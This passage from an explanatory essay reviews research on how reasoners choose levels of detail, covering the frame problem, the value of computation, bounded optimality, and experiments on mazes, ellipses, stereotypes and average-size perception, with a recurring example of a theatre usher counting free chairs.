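Turner and colleagues then simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid. On each trial a reward appears in one of two places, and the agent has a limited number of bits for representing where it is and which place to head for. They define a task's complexity as the fewest bits with which the agent can still act perfectly. The task is most complex when the two places are opposite corners, because the agent needs different moves for each. It is less complex when they are adjacent corners,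 because some of the same moves bring the agent closer to both.

When the agent had too few bits, it concentrated on the closer of the two rewards, especially if that one also appeared more often. If both were equally easy to reach and equally common, it compromised. With rewards on opposite edges, for example, it moved towards each edge half of the time, regardless of where the reward was.

Having too few bits can also hurt performance more on a task that needs few to begin with. With rewards on opposite edges, the agent performed almost perfectly with one bit, which encoded whether to go up or down. Below one bit its performance fell steeply, and with very little capacity it did worse than on the more complex task with rewards in adjacent corners. In that task the two goals had moves in common, so a very coarse model could still help with both.

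These results measure accuracy by how closely the agent imitates the best plan, not by how much payoff it loses. A harmless departure from the best plan can therefore count as much as a costly one. Turner and colleagues prove a link between the two. If D is the average departure from the best plan and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss in value is at most

√D / (√2 (1 − γ)²),

where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.95, however, this is more than the largest possible loss of 20 unless D is below 0.005. The simulations are therefore better evidence about which tasks conflict than about how much the conflict costs.

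In the lecture room, the usher may be able to take on a second task without remembering anything more. Seating a party of four and telling the kitchen how many cups to put out both depend on the number of free chairs, so the same count serves for both. Helping the visitor on crutches depends instead on whether chair 1 is free. Remembering that as well as the count takes almost one extra bit, if the chairs are independent and each is equally likely to be free or occupied.

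## How a reasoner can choose its level of detail

A coarse model saves computation only if the reasoner can find it without using up the saving. There is a simple argument that this is impossible:

1. A reasoner can safely ignore a detail only after finding out that it makes no difference to the answer.
2. Finding that out means examining the detail.
3. Examining every detail takes at least as much computation as using the detailed model.

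If all three are true, a reasoner who chooses a level of detail safely might as well have kept the detailed model.

Some mathematical methods for finding a good grouping seem to require the detailed work that grouping is meant to save. Genewein and colleagues' procedure, which weighs payoff against the amount of information used, calculates the payoff of every action in every detailed state. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman solved each detailed problem before they grouped its states. An usher who used such a method to decide whether a count of free chairs was enough would first have to go through all 1,048,576 arrangements of free and taken chairs.

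### The frame problem

Philosophers know a version of this difficulty as the *frame problem*. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had a record of where the bomb was but didn't work out that pulling the wagon would also move the bomb. The next robot, R1D1, works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, listing thousands of consequences to ignore.

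R2D1 classifies everything correctly but fails because classifying takes too long. Dennett concludes that a reasoner has to ignore most of what it knows without checking each item first. More knowledge wouldn't help, because even if R1D1 had the exact probability of every consequence of pulling the wagon, it would still have to find the one that matters.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term "frame problem" for a narrower difficulty than the one Dennett describes. A program that reasons by formal logic needs rules for what an action leaves unchanged, such as that moving a block doesn't alter its colour, and the number of these rules quickly becomes unmanageable. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the problem in Dennett's broader sense as the difficulty of explaining how a system that isn't magic can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context. People manage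 this well enough to make a sandwich at midnight, so something in the three-step argument must be wrong, or matter less than it seems to.

### Using the same categories many times

Suppose choosing a set of categories really does take as much computation as the argument says. The reasoner pays that cost once and can then use the categories for years. If building the coarse model costs B, it pays for itself after n uses, where

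n = B / (d − c − u).

Here d is the computation needed to answer a query with the detailed model, c is the computation needed with the coarse one, and u is the upkeep and loss from mistakes that the coarse model adds per use.

Suppose the usher needs 60 seconds to decide to keep a count of free chairs and to make the first count. Checking whether a party can sit down takes ten seconds with the list and one second with the count, but updating the count takes three seconds per question. The count therefore saves six seconds per question and makes up for the initial 60 seconds after ten questions. If one answer in 50 is wrong because a free chair turns out to be broken, and each mistake takes 100 seconds to sort out, mistakes add an average of two seconds per question, and making up the initial time takes 15 questions. If updates and mistakes together take nine seconds or more per question,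 the count never saves time overall.

The same calculation applies to switching between levels during a task. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras) describes an agent that crosses a grid of 16 cells and can also treat the grid as four large blocks. Each move carries a penalty of 0.55 on the fine grid and 0.15 on the coarse one, because the fine grid requires more information processing. Switching to the coarse grid adds a penalty of about 2, and switching back adds 1. Crossing from corner to opposite corner takes six fine moves, for a total penalty of 3.3. The coarse route takes two moves and both switches, which also comes to 3.3. These totals leave out obstacles, wrong turns and discounting. On a grid twice as wide and twice as high, with blocks of the same size, the total would be 7.7 for the fine route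 and 3.9 for the coarse one.

Reuse therefore defeats the argument when the same kind of question comes up often enough. It doesn't help with a question that someone asks only once, or with a problem that is unlikely to recur, such as R1's task of rescuing its battery from a bomb.

### Splitting only where the answer might change

A reasoner can sometimes find out that a detail is irrelevant without examining it. Suppose the 20 chairs stand in five rows of four. The usher knows that five chairs are free, and a party of four wants a row to itself. The count alone doesn't show whether any row is empty, so the usher looks at the front row and sees two free chairs. The other four rows have only three free chairs between them, so none of them can be empty. The usher now knows that the party can't have its own row, after looking at only four of the 20 chairs.

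In this method the usher starts with the whole room as one group, takes out one row at a time, and stops once nothing in the remaining rows could change the answer. Here, that is after seeing two free chairs. If all arrangements of the five free chairs are equally likely, the usher looks at 2.1 rows on average. The usher looks at four rows at most, because he or she can then work out what is in the fifth from the count.

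Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses a related idea for planning problems. The planner begins with a very coarse model and works on its estimates of how good each situation is. The largest error in those estimates is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The learning error is how much the estimates would still change after another round of calculation with the present model. The abstraction error is a limit on how much the cases that the model treats as alike differ in their payoffs and consequences.

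Further work with the same model reduces only the learning error. If the abstraction error is 0.2, reducing the learning error from 1 to 0.2 lowers their sum from 1.2 to 0.4, but eliminating the remaining learning error lowers the sum only to 0.2. Rosas therefore has the planner move to a finer model as soon as the learning error is about as large as the abstraction error. The planner stops when its estimates are accurate enough or it runs out of time or memory.

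Rosas tested this on three small problems: navigating four rooms, the taxi problem that Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman also used, and fetching the key needed to open a door. The table shows how much detail the model contained when its plan first became optimal. Rosas measures detail in bits and converts it into an equivalent number of state-action pairs.

| Problem | Combinations in the detailed model | Share kept by an exact grouping | Share kept by Rosas's method |
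|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% |
| Key and door | 1,165 | 20% | 13% |

The exact grouping keeps more detail because it preserves the value of every action, including bad ones a good planner would never take. The differences the planner could ignore were mostly between places in the four-rooms problem and mostly between actions in the taxi problem, since picking up and dropping off passengers matter only in special situations.

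However, the method first needs a measure of how different any two combinations of state and action are, and with 1,664 combinations there are almost 1.4 million pairs to compare. The tests therefore show that good plans need surprisingly little detail, but not that a planner can find the right detail with little computation. For larger problems, Rosas suggests estimating the differences from samples, which these experiments didn't try. The usher's method takes little computation because simple arithmetic limits what the unseen rows could contain, and many problems have no such shortcut.

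### Stopping when more detail isn't worth it

The argument's requirement that the reasoner ignore details *safely* is also too strict. Of the 15,504 ways for five chairs to be free, only 80 leave a whole row empty. An usher who tells the party no without looking would be right in 99.5% of these cases, so checking may not be worth the time.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a general rule around 1990, building on earlier proposals by James Matheson and I. J. Good. As Schut and Wooldridge explain in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, the agent has to choose at each moment between thinking further and acting, and it compares the expected value of each. For a single piece of thinking or looking, k, the *value of computation* is

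VOC(k) = E[value of the best action after k] − value of the best action now − cost of k.

The full definition also counts any further computation that k makes worthwhile. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the reasoner should stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

For the visitor on crutches, checking chair 1 is worthwhile if the effort of checking is less than 1.5, which is what the usher loses by deciding from the count alone. Checking only chair 2 gains nothing, because it barely changes the chance that chair 1 is free, and the overflow room is the better choice whatever the result. The other 18 chairs are interchangeable with chair 2, so one calculation covers all 19, whereas R2D1 would have listed each one separately.

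A reasoner that considers only one computation at a time can stop too early. Suppose a row to itself would be worth $10 to the party of four, and looking at a row takes 2 cents' worth of the usher's time. The first row is empty in about one case in 1,000, so the first look is worth only about 1 cent, and an usher who thinks only one step ahead won't bother. But an usher who keeps looking until the answer is certain will find an empty row whenever there is one. On average, this is worth 5.2 cents and takes 2.1 looks, or 4.2 cents' worth of time, so looking is worthwhile.

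Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best rule also continues, so the one-step rule's only possible mistake about when to stop is stopping too early. They also prove that the average number of computations under the best rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the party of four, that limit is 5.2/2, or 2.6 looks.

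Deliberation can take much longer in an individual case than it does on average. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, a reasoner chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. The reasoner can simulate the uncertain option any number of times, with a small penalty for each simulation. They should continue while the numbers of successes and failures are nearly equal, and there is no limit to how many simulations that could take.

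The rule can fail because the reasoner has to estimate what a computation might reveal before doing it, usually by using the coarse model itself. If that model is wrong, the reasoner can also misjudge whether it needs more detail. For example, the figure of 80 arrangements in 15,504 is right only if people leave the room independently. If they come and go in groups that fill whole rows, empty rows are much more common, and an usher who trusts the count will stop looking too soon.

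### Which causes to include

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, ask a similar question about causes. In principle almost anything a person knows could bear on a question, so which variables are worth putting in the model? They look for the simplified model P* that minimises

KL(P ‖ P*) + cost of P*,

where P is the full model and KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures in bits how far the simplified model's answer to the query is from the full model's.

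In Icard and Goodman's first example, someone predicts whether air pressure will be high or low from a record of sunny and cloudy days. The record could go back forever, so the full model is infinite. If including another day counts against a model as much as losing 0.02 bits of accuracy, the best model contains between one and three days, depending on how persistent the weather is. If each day counts for more than 0.148 bits, one day is best for every level of persistence they tried.

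In their second example, a reasoner has to judge whether Mary, who is wearing cycling gloves, has her bicycle with her. The gloves suggest that she is going cycling, but she might also be wearing them because she has lost her usual pair. Icard and Goodman calculated how much a reasoner loses by ignoring the possibility of a lost pair, averaging over more than seven million combinations of probabilities. For a reasoner who answers by imagining a single case, the average loss was 0.024, where a right answer is worth 1. If considering the possibility takes effort worth more than that, it is better on average to ignore it.

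Ignoring the other explanation can even make a reasoner more accurate. In one example, the true probability that Mary has her bicycle is 67%, but the simplified model gives 96%. A reasoner who imagines a single case is right 66% of the time with the simplified model and only 56% of the time with the full one, because the overestimate leads them to give the more likely answer more often. The advantage disappears for someone who can calculate the probabilities exactly, because the more likely answer is the same under both models.

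Icard and Goodman find the best simplified model by comparing each candidate with the full model. They describe this as a "god's eye" point of view and leave open how a mind could pick the right model when it needs one. Their analysis identifies what a good choice would be, but a reasoner who used it to choose would already have done the full model's computation.

### Choosing how to choose

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and it may not be worth doing. To find out whether it is, the reasoner would have to estimate the value of making that estimate, and so on. These higher-level estimates don't necessarily get easier. Russell and Subramanian say in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding which computations to perform is often harder than the original decision.

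Psychological models usually stop the regress by assumption. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, propose explaining people's ways of thinking as the best use of limited time and memory. They acknowledge that such a model may contain difficult steps that it treats as already solved, as if by an oracle. A researcher can then replace each such step with a more realistic one, but the question of how the mind learns to allocate its resources well remains open. (Whether people do allocate them well is a matter for experiments.)

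Russell and Subramanian prefer to change what the theory evaluates. Their standard, *bounded optimality*, applies to a whole program and not to each choice the program makes. If V(l, M, E) is how well program l does on machine M in environment E, including the effects of any delay, the bounded-optimal program is

the l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run.

One of their examples has three methods for making a decision. They take two, five and seven seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next ten seconds, and the program is judged on the best answer it has by then. Running only the seven-second method gives an average quality of 0.21, because the deadline usually falls before it finishes. Running the two-second method and then the five-second one gives 0.25, and no other sequence does better.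 A program that always does this is bounded-optimal, even though it never evaluates whether to keep computing. It is still bounded-optimal if the deadline happens to fall at six seconds, when starting with the five-second method would have given a better answer.

A theatre manager could choose the usher's routine in the same way. The manager might compare "always keep the count, and check chair 1 only if someone asks" with other routines over a whole season. The usher would then follow the best one without calculating the value of anything.

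Someone still has to find the best program, which seems harder than choosing a level of detail for one question. Russell and Subramanian found provably optimal programs only for very simple agents, and they expect strict optimality to be difficult to achieve when there are more programs to choose from. They also offer a weaker standard, under which a program is good enough if it could match any rival when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. In the example with three methods, a single program that works for any deadline needs a machine four times as fast to match the program designed for the actual deadline.

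But the reasoner no longer has to repeat the search for each decision. A designer or evolution can do the search beforehand, or the reasoner can do it gradually by learning. *Learning to select computations* treats the choice of computations as a planning problem in which the states are the reasoner's beliefs and the actions are computations. A solution is a rule that the reasoner can learn in advance and apply quickly. The break-even sum then applies to the whole rule, and B can be very large if the rule guides thousands of decisions.

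Because of the regress, a reasoner still can't justify every choice of detail by calculation. To prove that a coarse model is adequate for a question, it may have to run the detailed model. But it can save computation without that proof if its way of choosing works well on average. Dennett's R2D1 fails because, while a bomb is ticking, it tries to show one by one that consequences are irrelevant. A program with a high V(l, M, E) wouldn't spend its time that way.

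### When the goals change

A rule that worked well in the past may work poorly for new questions, and this affects the break-even calculation. If there is a probability p after each use that the reasoner's goals will change and make the categories useless, the categories last for 1/p uses on average. The usher's count takes ten questions to save as much computation as was used to build it, so it isn't worth building if p is more than 10%.

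How hard it is to switch to a finer level of detail also depends on whether the reasoner can still get the detail it dropped. If a visitor on crutches arrives at nine o'clock, an usher who has kept only the count can walk over to chair 1 to see if it's free, but the usher can't tell the police the next morning who was sitting there.

In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis argues that someone who may face many different tasks can't optimise for each one separately, so they need representations of the world flexible enough to adapt. One way is to keep slightly more detail than present goals require. An usher with a count for each of the five rows can add them up to get the total, and can also tell the party of four whether a row is empty. However, the usher must correct two counts whenever someone moves to a different row. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how likely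 such requests are, which the usher may not know.

A change of goal can call for a finer model even if nothing else has changed. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) simulate an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line. Its goal is to finish near one point and avoid another, and it sorts its possible ways of moving into three categories: those that favour the target, the place to avoid, or neither. It can change how it moves only by a limited amount at a time. With the target at position 2, one change was enough to reach the favourable category. When Amir and colleagues moved the target to 2.5, one change was no longer enough, so their method split off an intermediate category that the agent could pass through on the way. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows that a category can be accurate and still too coarse to act on.

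Dennett raises a related worry about stereotypes. Some AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s, among them Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, gave programs a stock of typical situations, with a list of what to notice and what to take for granted in each. Dennett calls this an attempt to solve in advance the frame problems a program is likely to meet. The programs worked when events followed the stereotype or an expected variation on it, but otherwise they typically couldn't recover until a designer added the new case.

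People also rely on stereotypes, but they can often tell when one has stopped working. As a minimal test, Dennett suggests that a robot making a midnight snack should be surprised to find the beer glass glued to the shelf. Surprise is a signal that a model needs more detail, and detecting it takes little computation because the reasoner has to compare only what happened with what they expected. Icard and Goodman mention evidence that people add a new cause to their picture of a situation when they meet an apparent contradiction. An usher who has counted five free seats, and then sees a party of four come back out because they couldn't find seats, has a reason to check the chairs.

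Surprise is a less useful signal for revising a model when the goals have changed but the facts haven't, because the old model's predictions may all still come true. Russell and Subramanian expect a learning agent to have no stable best design if its program is too small to handle everything it encounters. The agent will have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite its program as it becomes obsolete, which leaves each set of categories less time to save as much computation as was spent building it.

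## Experiments on when people leave out detail

If people leave out detail to save effort, they should leave out more when the detail is less useful and when the task is harder. Psychologists have tested the first prediction mainly with mazes, and the second by asking people to judge shapes at different levels of precision. Social psychologists have also tested whether categorizing a person frees attention for something else.

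### Ignoring obstacles in a maze

A *task construal* is the simplified version of a task that someone plans with. For example, someone moving around a living room might plan with the coffee table in mind and leave out the couch. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people balance a construal's usefulness against its complexity, which they call *value-guided construal*. The best construal c is the one with the highest value of

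U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for the simplified task, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real one, and |c| is the number of elements in the construal. For example, if the construal leaves out the couch, the best plan for the simplified room may run into the couch in the real one.

In Ho and colleagues' mazes, each step subtracts 1 from the score, and so does each obstacle the planner includes in the construal. Suppose one obstacle blocks a 10-step route and the best way around it takes 14 steps. A planner who includes only that obstacle scores about −15. Including a second obstacle that the route avoids anyway lowers the score to about −16. A planner who leaves out the first obstacle walks into it and stays there, because the plan contains no way around it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for being stuck add up to about 100. The best construal therefore includes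 only the obstacle that blocks the route.

In the first experiment, participants steered a blue circle to a goal through 12 mazes. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles. Participants earned 10 cents for each maze they finished without pausing too long. Afterwards they saw each obstacle highlighted and rated how aware of it they had been on an eight-point scale. Ho and colleagues analysed the answers of 161 people.

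Each maze had seven obstacles, which allowed 128 possible construals. Ho and colleagues used a computer to evaluate all of them for each maze, then calculated from the results how likely a nearly optimal planner would be to include each obstacle. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that the planner was more likely to include. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in that probability.

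However, people may remember an obstacle just because they passed it. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four more mazes containing obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it. The obstacles disappeared after the first move, so participants had to plan the whole route beforehand. Seventy-eight people then saw two possible positions for each obstacle and chose the one where it had been. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the predicted probability.

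Two control groups took the same memory test without having planned a route. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The theory still improved predictions of what people remembered after Ho and colleagues allowed for the control groups' answers, so seeing the maze or moving through it does not fully explain those memories. The theory's association with correct recall shrank by about a tenth, while its association with awareness ratings, which they collected from separate groups, shrank by more than two thirds. The recall test is therefore the better evidence that planning matters.

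Ho and colleagues also compared the theory with ten other predictors of which obstacles people notice. Some measured an obstacle's distance from, for example, the route or the goal. Others came from theories in which people plan with the full maze and notice certain obstacles as a side effect, for example because they imagine the most promising moves first. The researchers put all eleven predictors into one statistical model, removed each in turn, and recorded how much worse the model fitted the data. A higher number in the table means the predictor contributed more.

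| Measure | Loss of fit without value-guided construal | Largest loss of fit without another predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, original mazes | 499 | 1,080 (distance from the route taken) |
| Awareness, original mazes with obstacles that disappeared | 280 | 508 (distance from the route taken) |
| The same, but asked after only two steps | 204 | 244 (distance from the best route) |
| Awareness, mazes with important distant obstacles | 484 | 72 (distance from the route taken) |
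| Correct recall, mazes with important distant obstacles | 112 | 6 (distance from the route taken) |

In the original mazes, distance from the route predicted awareness better than the theory did, but the theory did much better in the mazes that Ho and colleagues built to separate the two explanations. The second result is good evidence that people attend to what matters for the plan and not only to what is nearby, though it comes from just four mazes.

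These experiments are more about leaving things out than grouping them. Each obstacle is either in the construal or not, and nobody had to replace several obstacles with a summary such as "the left side is mostly blocked". Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find good construals. Their computer planned a route for each of the 128 possible construals, which takes far more computation than planning once with all seven obstacles.

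### Building the model while planning

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people avoid this problem by not choosing a construal in advance. In their model, the planner starts with only the circle, the goal and the central cross, and then repeats three steps:

1. Imagine the next part of the route.
2. Look at the real maze around that point for anything in the way.
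3. Add any such obstacle to the construal, and sometimes forget one that hasn't mattered for a while.

The planner never has to work out that a distant obstacle is irrelevant, because the imagined route doesn't go near it. It can therefore ignore a detail without examining it first, contrary to the argument that a reasoner must do so, but it has no guarantee that the ignored details make no difference.

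The two theories differ when, for example, two routes look equally short but an obstacle blocks one of them further along. In Ho and colleagues' theory, a good planner includes that obstacle, whereas in Chen and colleagues' theory, people include it only if they happen to try the blocked route first.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine of Ho and colleagues' experiments. In the recall test, the just-in-time model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with people's answers, and value-guided construal's had a correlation of 0.93. The two sets of predictions were so similar to each other that this test could hardly distinguish between the theories.

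Two other experiments separated the two models better. In these, 167 and 179 people started with the obstacles hidden and could reveal each one by moving the mouse over it. Ho and colleagues had found that value-guided construal predicted which obstacles people would reveal, and contributed more than any of the ten other predictors. But the just-in-time model, which wasn't among those ten, had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with people's choices, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. This makes sense, since people can't decide that an obstacle is irrelevant before they know where it is. It is less clear that people also build their model gradually when they can see the whole maze from the start.

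The just-in-time method also saved effort in simulations. In 40 randomly generated mazes, it included fewer obstacles in its construals on average than value-guided construal did, without producing worse plans. Chen and colleagues also scored several methods on route length, the number of positions examined during planning and the number of obstacles in the construal, using different weights for these measures. The just-in-time method scored best for most weights. Value-guided construal scored best only when there was no penalty for examining positions and a small one for remembering obstacles. When the penalty was large for examining positions and small for remembering obstacles, it was best to include every obstacle, presumably because a planner who knows them all wastes less computation on blocked routes.

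Chen and colleagues also found support for their account in a task where people predict where a ball will land after falling through obstacles. In both tasks, the whole scene stays visible, and objects affect only what comes close to them. The method may not work for an usher planning tomorrow's seating from memory, who can't look again for details that turn out to matter.

Other follow-up studies try to infer someone's construal from their behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers, who may attend to other cars but ignore the ice. It notes that earlier work on value-guided construal used simple tasks with a limited set of positions and moves, to keep the experiments well controlled. It is therefore uncertain how well the results apply to tasks like driving.

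*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) describes a program that infers people's goals from their actions. In the hardest case, the person being observed doesn't understand the notches in a maze. A program that didn't account for this possibility assigned high probability to a badly wrong conclusion about the person's goals. Allowing for a simplified construal corrected the error and brought the program's inferences closer to those of human participants. People apparently make some allowance for what others leave out, although this is evidence about how they judge other planners, not how they plan themselves.

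### Dividing a journey into stages

People also simplify planning by dividing a task into stages, which resembles grouping more than leaving out obstacles does. In *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020) give the example of someone planning a walk from work to the post office, who first works out how to reach a familiar café and then how to get from there to the post office.

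This saves computation because the number of places to consider grows faster than the distance. On an open grid, the number of squares within d steps grows roughly in proportion to d². Two searches of half the distance therefore cover about half as many squares in total, since

2 × (d/2)² = d²/2.

In one of Correa and colleagues' examples, a planner who searched in every direction examined 49 squares without an intermediate goal and 26 with one. For a planner who tried the most promising directions first, the number fell from 28 to 13. Both reductions assume the best intermediate goal, and a badly placed one can make the route longer or the search harder.

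Correa and colleagues compared their theory with earlier experiments by Solway and colleagues, in which people found their way around networks of places. One network had two regions joined by a single place, a *bottleneck*. When participants had to name a place on their planned route, they tended to name the bottleneck first. When they had to judge whether a place was on the route, they were quicker if it was the bottleneck. Both results fit the theory, in which the bottleneck was the best intermediate goal.

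In another of Solway and colleagues' experiments, participants chose where to put a bus stop that would help them make deliveries around a different network, and they overwhelmingly chose bottlenecks. But according to Correa and colleagues' calculations, no intermediate goal would have saved any effort in that network. They suggest that choosing a bus stop may involve a different process from planning a route. Or people may notice the boundaries between regions even when this doesn't make planning easier. Either way, people who divide a task at a natural boundary aren't necessarily doing it to save effort.

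### Choosing a coarser answer

In the maze experiments, Ho and colleagues mostly varied how useful each detail was. Lindig-León and colleagues instead varied how hard details were to obtain. Their participants judged the roundness of ellipses, with the same payoffs as in the animal guessing game that introduced the trade-off between accuracy and information.

The experiment used 12 ellipses, ranging from almost a vertical line to almost a circle. Each appeared for half a second as a set of dots moving along an invisible outline, surrounded by other dots moving at random. Participants then pressed one of 21 buttons, each covering a range of roundness: 12 narrow ones worth 1 point, six wider ones worth 0.8 and three very wide ones worth 0.6.

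The pictures had three levels of difficulty, and participants had either 5 seconds or 0.45 seconds to respond, which made six conditions. Eleven people took part, including the lead author, who presumably knew what the theory predicted. The group was small, but each person made 600 judgements per condition, or 3,600 in total, which was enough to measure individual behaviour in some detail.

A simple computer program could identify every ellipse perfectly at all three levels of difficulty, so the pictures always contained enough information for a precise answer. People were limited by their ability to extract that information. This matters because even a perfectly rational person with unlimited processing power would give a vague answer if the picture were ambiguous.

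As the task became harder, participants shifted towards the wider buttons, although individuals varied considerably. They were right about 70% of the time in the easy and medium pictures and about 60% in the hard ones, and their average score fell only slightly. All of them did the conditions in the same order, with the easiest pictures first. Lindig-León and colleagues chose this order so that practice would work against the effect they expected. Because the hard pictures came later, tiredness may also have contributed to the shift, though the researchers spread the roughly seven hours of training and testing over two days to limit it.

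The researchers also compared each person's score with the best score possible for the amount of information in their answers. They defined efficiency as

(actual score − score without information) / (best possible score − score without information).

Someone who always presses the same wide button averages 0.20 points. If another person's answers contain enough information to earn 0.70 points, but that person earns 0.55, they have gained 0.35 of the possible 0.50 points above that baseline. Their efficiency is 70%, which was about the average in the experiment.

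People fell short of the best possible score, but they used extra information close to ideally. When the task became easier, their average score rose by 0.22 points for each additional bit, almost the same as the theoretical figure of 0.21.

Lindig-León and colleagues tested several explanations for the shortfall. If participants had kept fixed habits about which buttons to press, they wouldn't have changed levels as they did. Allowing for attitudes to risk didn't help much either, and lowered the estimated efficiency to about 60%. The most successful explanations assumed noisy perception, meaning that people confuse an ellipse with others of similar roundness. This fits participants' behaviour at least for the extreme shapes, because they used narrower buttons for the flattest and roundest ellipses, which are easier to recognise.

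The original theory assumes people can distribute their errors however earns the most points, but in practice people mix up similar shapes. Some of the missing 30% may therefore reflect how perception works rather than a bad choice of level. However, the noisy-perception models predicted that people would wait until they could judge the ellipses very precisely before using the narrowest buttons, and participants used them sooner.

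People may also have judged each ellipse as precisely as they could, then pressed a wide button if they weren't confident. The coarse answer would then protect them from mistakes but save no effort in looking. Lindig-León and colleagues reply that confidence in a single answer isn't enough to choose the best button, because the levels carry different rewards and a participant needs to know the chance of being right at each. This is true, but a participant could estimate those chances after looking as carefully as possible. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people choose sensible levels for their answers than that they think in coarser categories from the start. The researchers also supplied the categories, so the experiment doesn't show how people would form their own.

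### Stereotypes and spare attention

If a category saves effort, someone who uses it should have more attention left for other things. Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen (1994) tested this in *Stereotypes as energy-saving devices* by giving people two tasks at once. One was to form impressions of other people, sometimes with the help of a stereotype label. In the first of three studies, participants who received labels did better on the other task.

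The second study repeated the procedure with labels shown too briefly for participants to notice consciously, and found the same benefit. This suggests that a stereotype can save people effort even when they don't decide to use it. The third study instead measured spare attention by how quickly participants reacted to a signal, since people usually react more slowly when their main task takes more attention. The labels again appeared to free some attention. The results held for a range of social stereotypes.

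This tests saved effort more directly than the mazes or the ellipses, but the finding may not be reliable. Henesy (2021), in *Do Stereotypes Simplify Cognitive Processing?*, repeated the first study with similar materials and procedures, found no improvement on the second task, and concluded that this casts doubt on the original result. The replication was an undergraduate thesis, and a single failure can be due to chance or small differences in method, so it justifies caution but does not refute the original result.

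A related doubt applies to the second study, which relied on labels that participants didn't notice. *What Does It Take to Activate Stereotypes?* describes an attempt to replicate two experiments from 1996. In one, people had been quicker to classify a first name as male or female if they had just seen a word stereotypically associated with that gender. According to the paper's subtitle, simple primes (brief cues like these words) "don't seem enough" to activate stereotypes. Macrae and colleagues used a different task and gave people the category itself, so the replication doesn't test their claim directly. But it does make it less safe to assume that a brief cue will bring a stereotype to mind.

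In *The perceptual determinants of person construal*, Cloutier, Mason and Macrae (2005) ran three experiments with faces, some of them upside down, blurred or shown very briefly. Participants extracted information about a person's category more efficiently than information about the person's identity. This supports the effort-saving account's claim that a coarse description takes less work. It doesn't show that people use the attention they save for something else, which the two-task studies were meant to test.

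Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much the members of a group differ. Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023), in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, simulated a learner that must choose which of several others to copy and benefits from copying one with similar preferences. The learner can store each individual's preferences, or only each group's average preferences and who belongs to each group.

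Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe one person's preferences. Storing the preferences of 100 people then takes 5,000 bits. If they belong to four equally common groups, storing the average preferences of each group takes 200 bits and recording everyone's group takes another 2 bits per person, for a total of 400 bits. The learner saves more than 90% of the storage but can no longer tell members of the same group apart.

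In the simulations, storing individuals was at least as good as storing groups when the penalty for storage was low enough, and the reverse was true when the penalty was high enough. In between, storing groups was better if their members were similar, and became less useful as the members varied more. The simulations had no human participants, so they indicate when someone would do well to stop relying on a stereotype, but not whether people actually stop.

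## Experiments on what people lose by summarising

Someone who remembers only the average of a group may be unable to answer questions about its members. They may also use the average to answer a question that depends on the total. Experiments on vision have measured how much detail people lose, and experiments on prices and probabilities suggest that people often rely on the wrong summary.

### Seeing the average size of a group

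Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, showed two students a group of spots for half a second, followed immediately by one or two test spots. Each group had 4, 8, 12 or 16 spots in four sizes, with equal numbers of each size. In the more varied groups, each size was 1.4 times as wide as the next one down, so the largest spots were almost three times as wide as the smallest. The students did three tasks:

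- say whether a single test spot had been in the group
- say which of two test spots had been in the group
- say whether a single test spot was larger or smaller than the group's average

The students did badly on questions about individual spots. Within the group's range of sizes, they said "yes" about as often to spots that had not been in the group as to spots that had, even though the two kinds differed in size by at least 18%. That is about three times the smallest difference people could detect when all the spots in a group were the same size. With two test spots to choose from, the students did only slightly better than chance. Having just four spots to remember didn't help.

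They judged the average much more accurately. Their error was typically 6 to 12% of the spot size for the varied groups, and 4 to 6% for groups whose spot sizes were only 5% apart. The error stayed the same or fell slightly as the number of spots rose. The students also had a rough idea of the range, since they usually rejected test spots that were larger or smaller than anything in the group.

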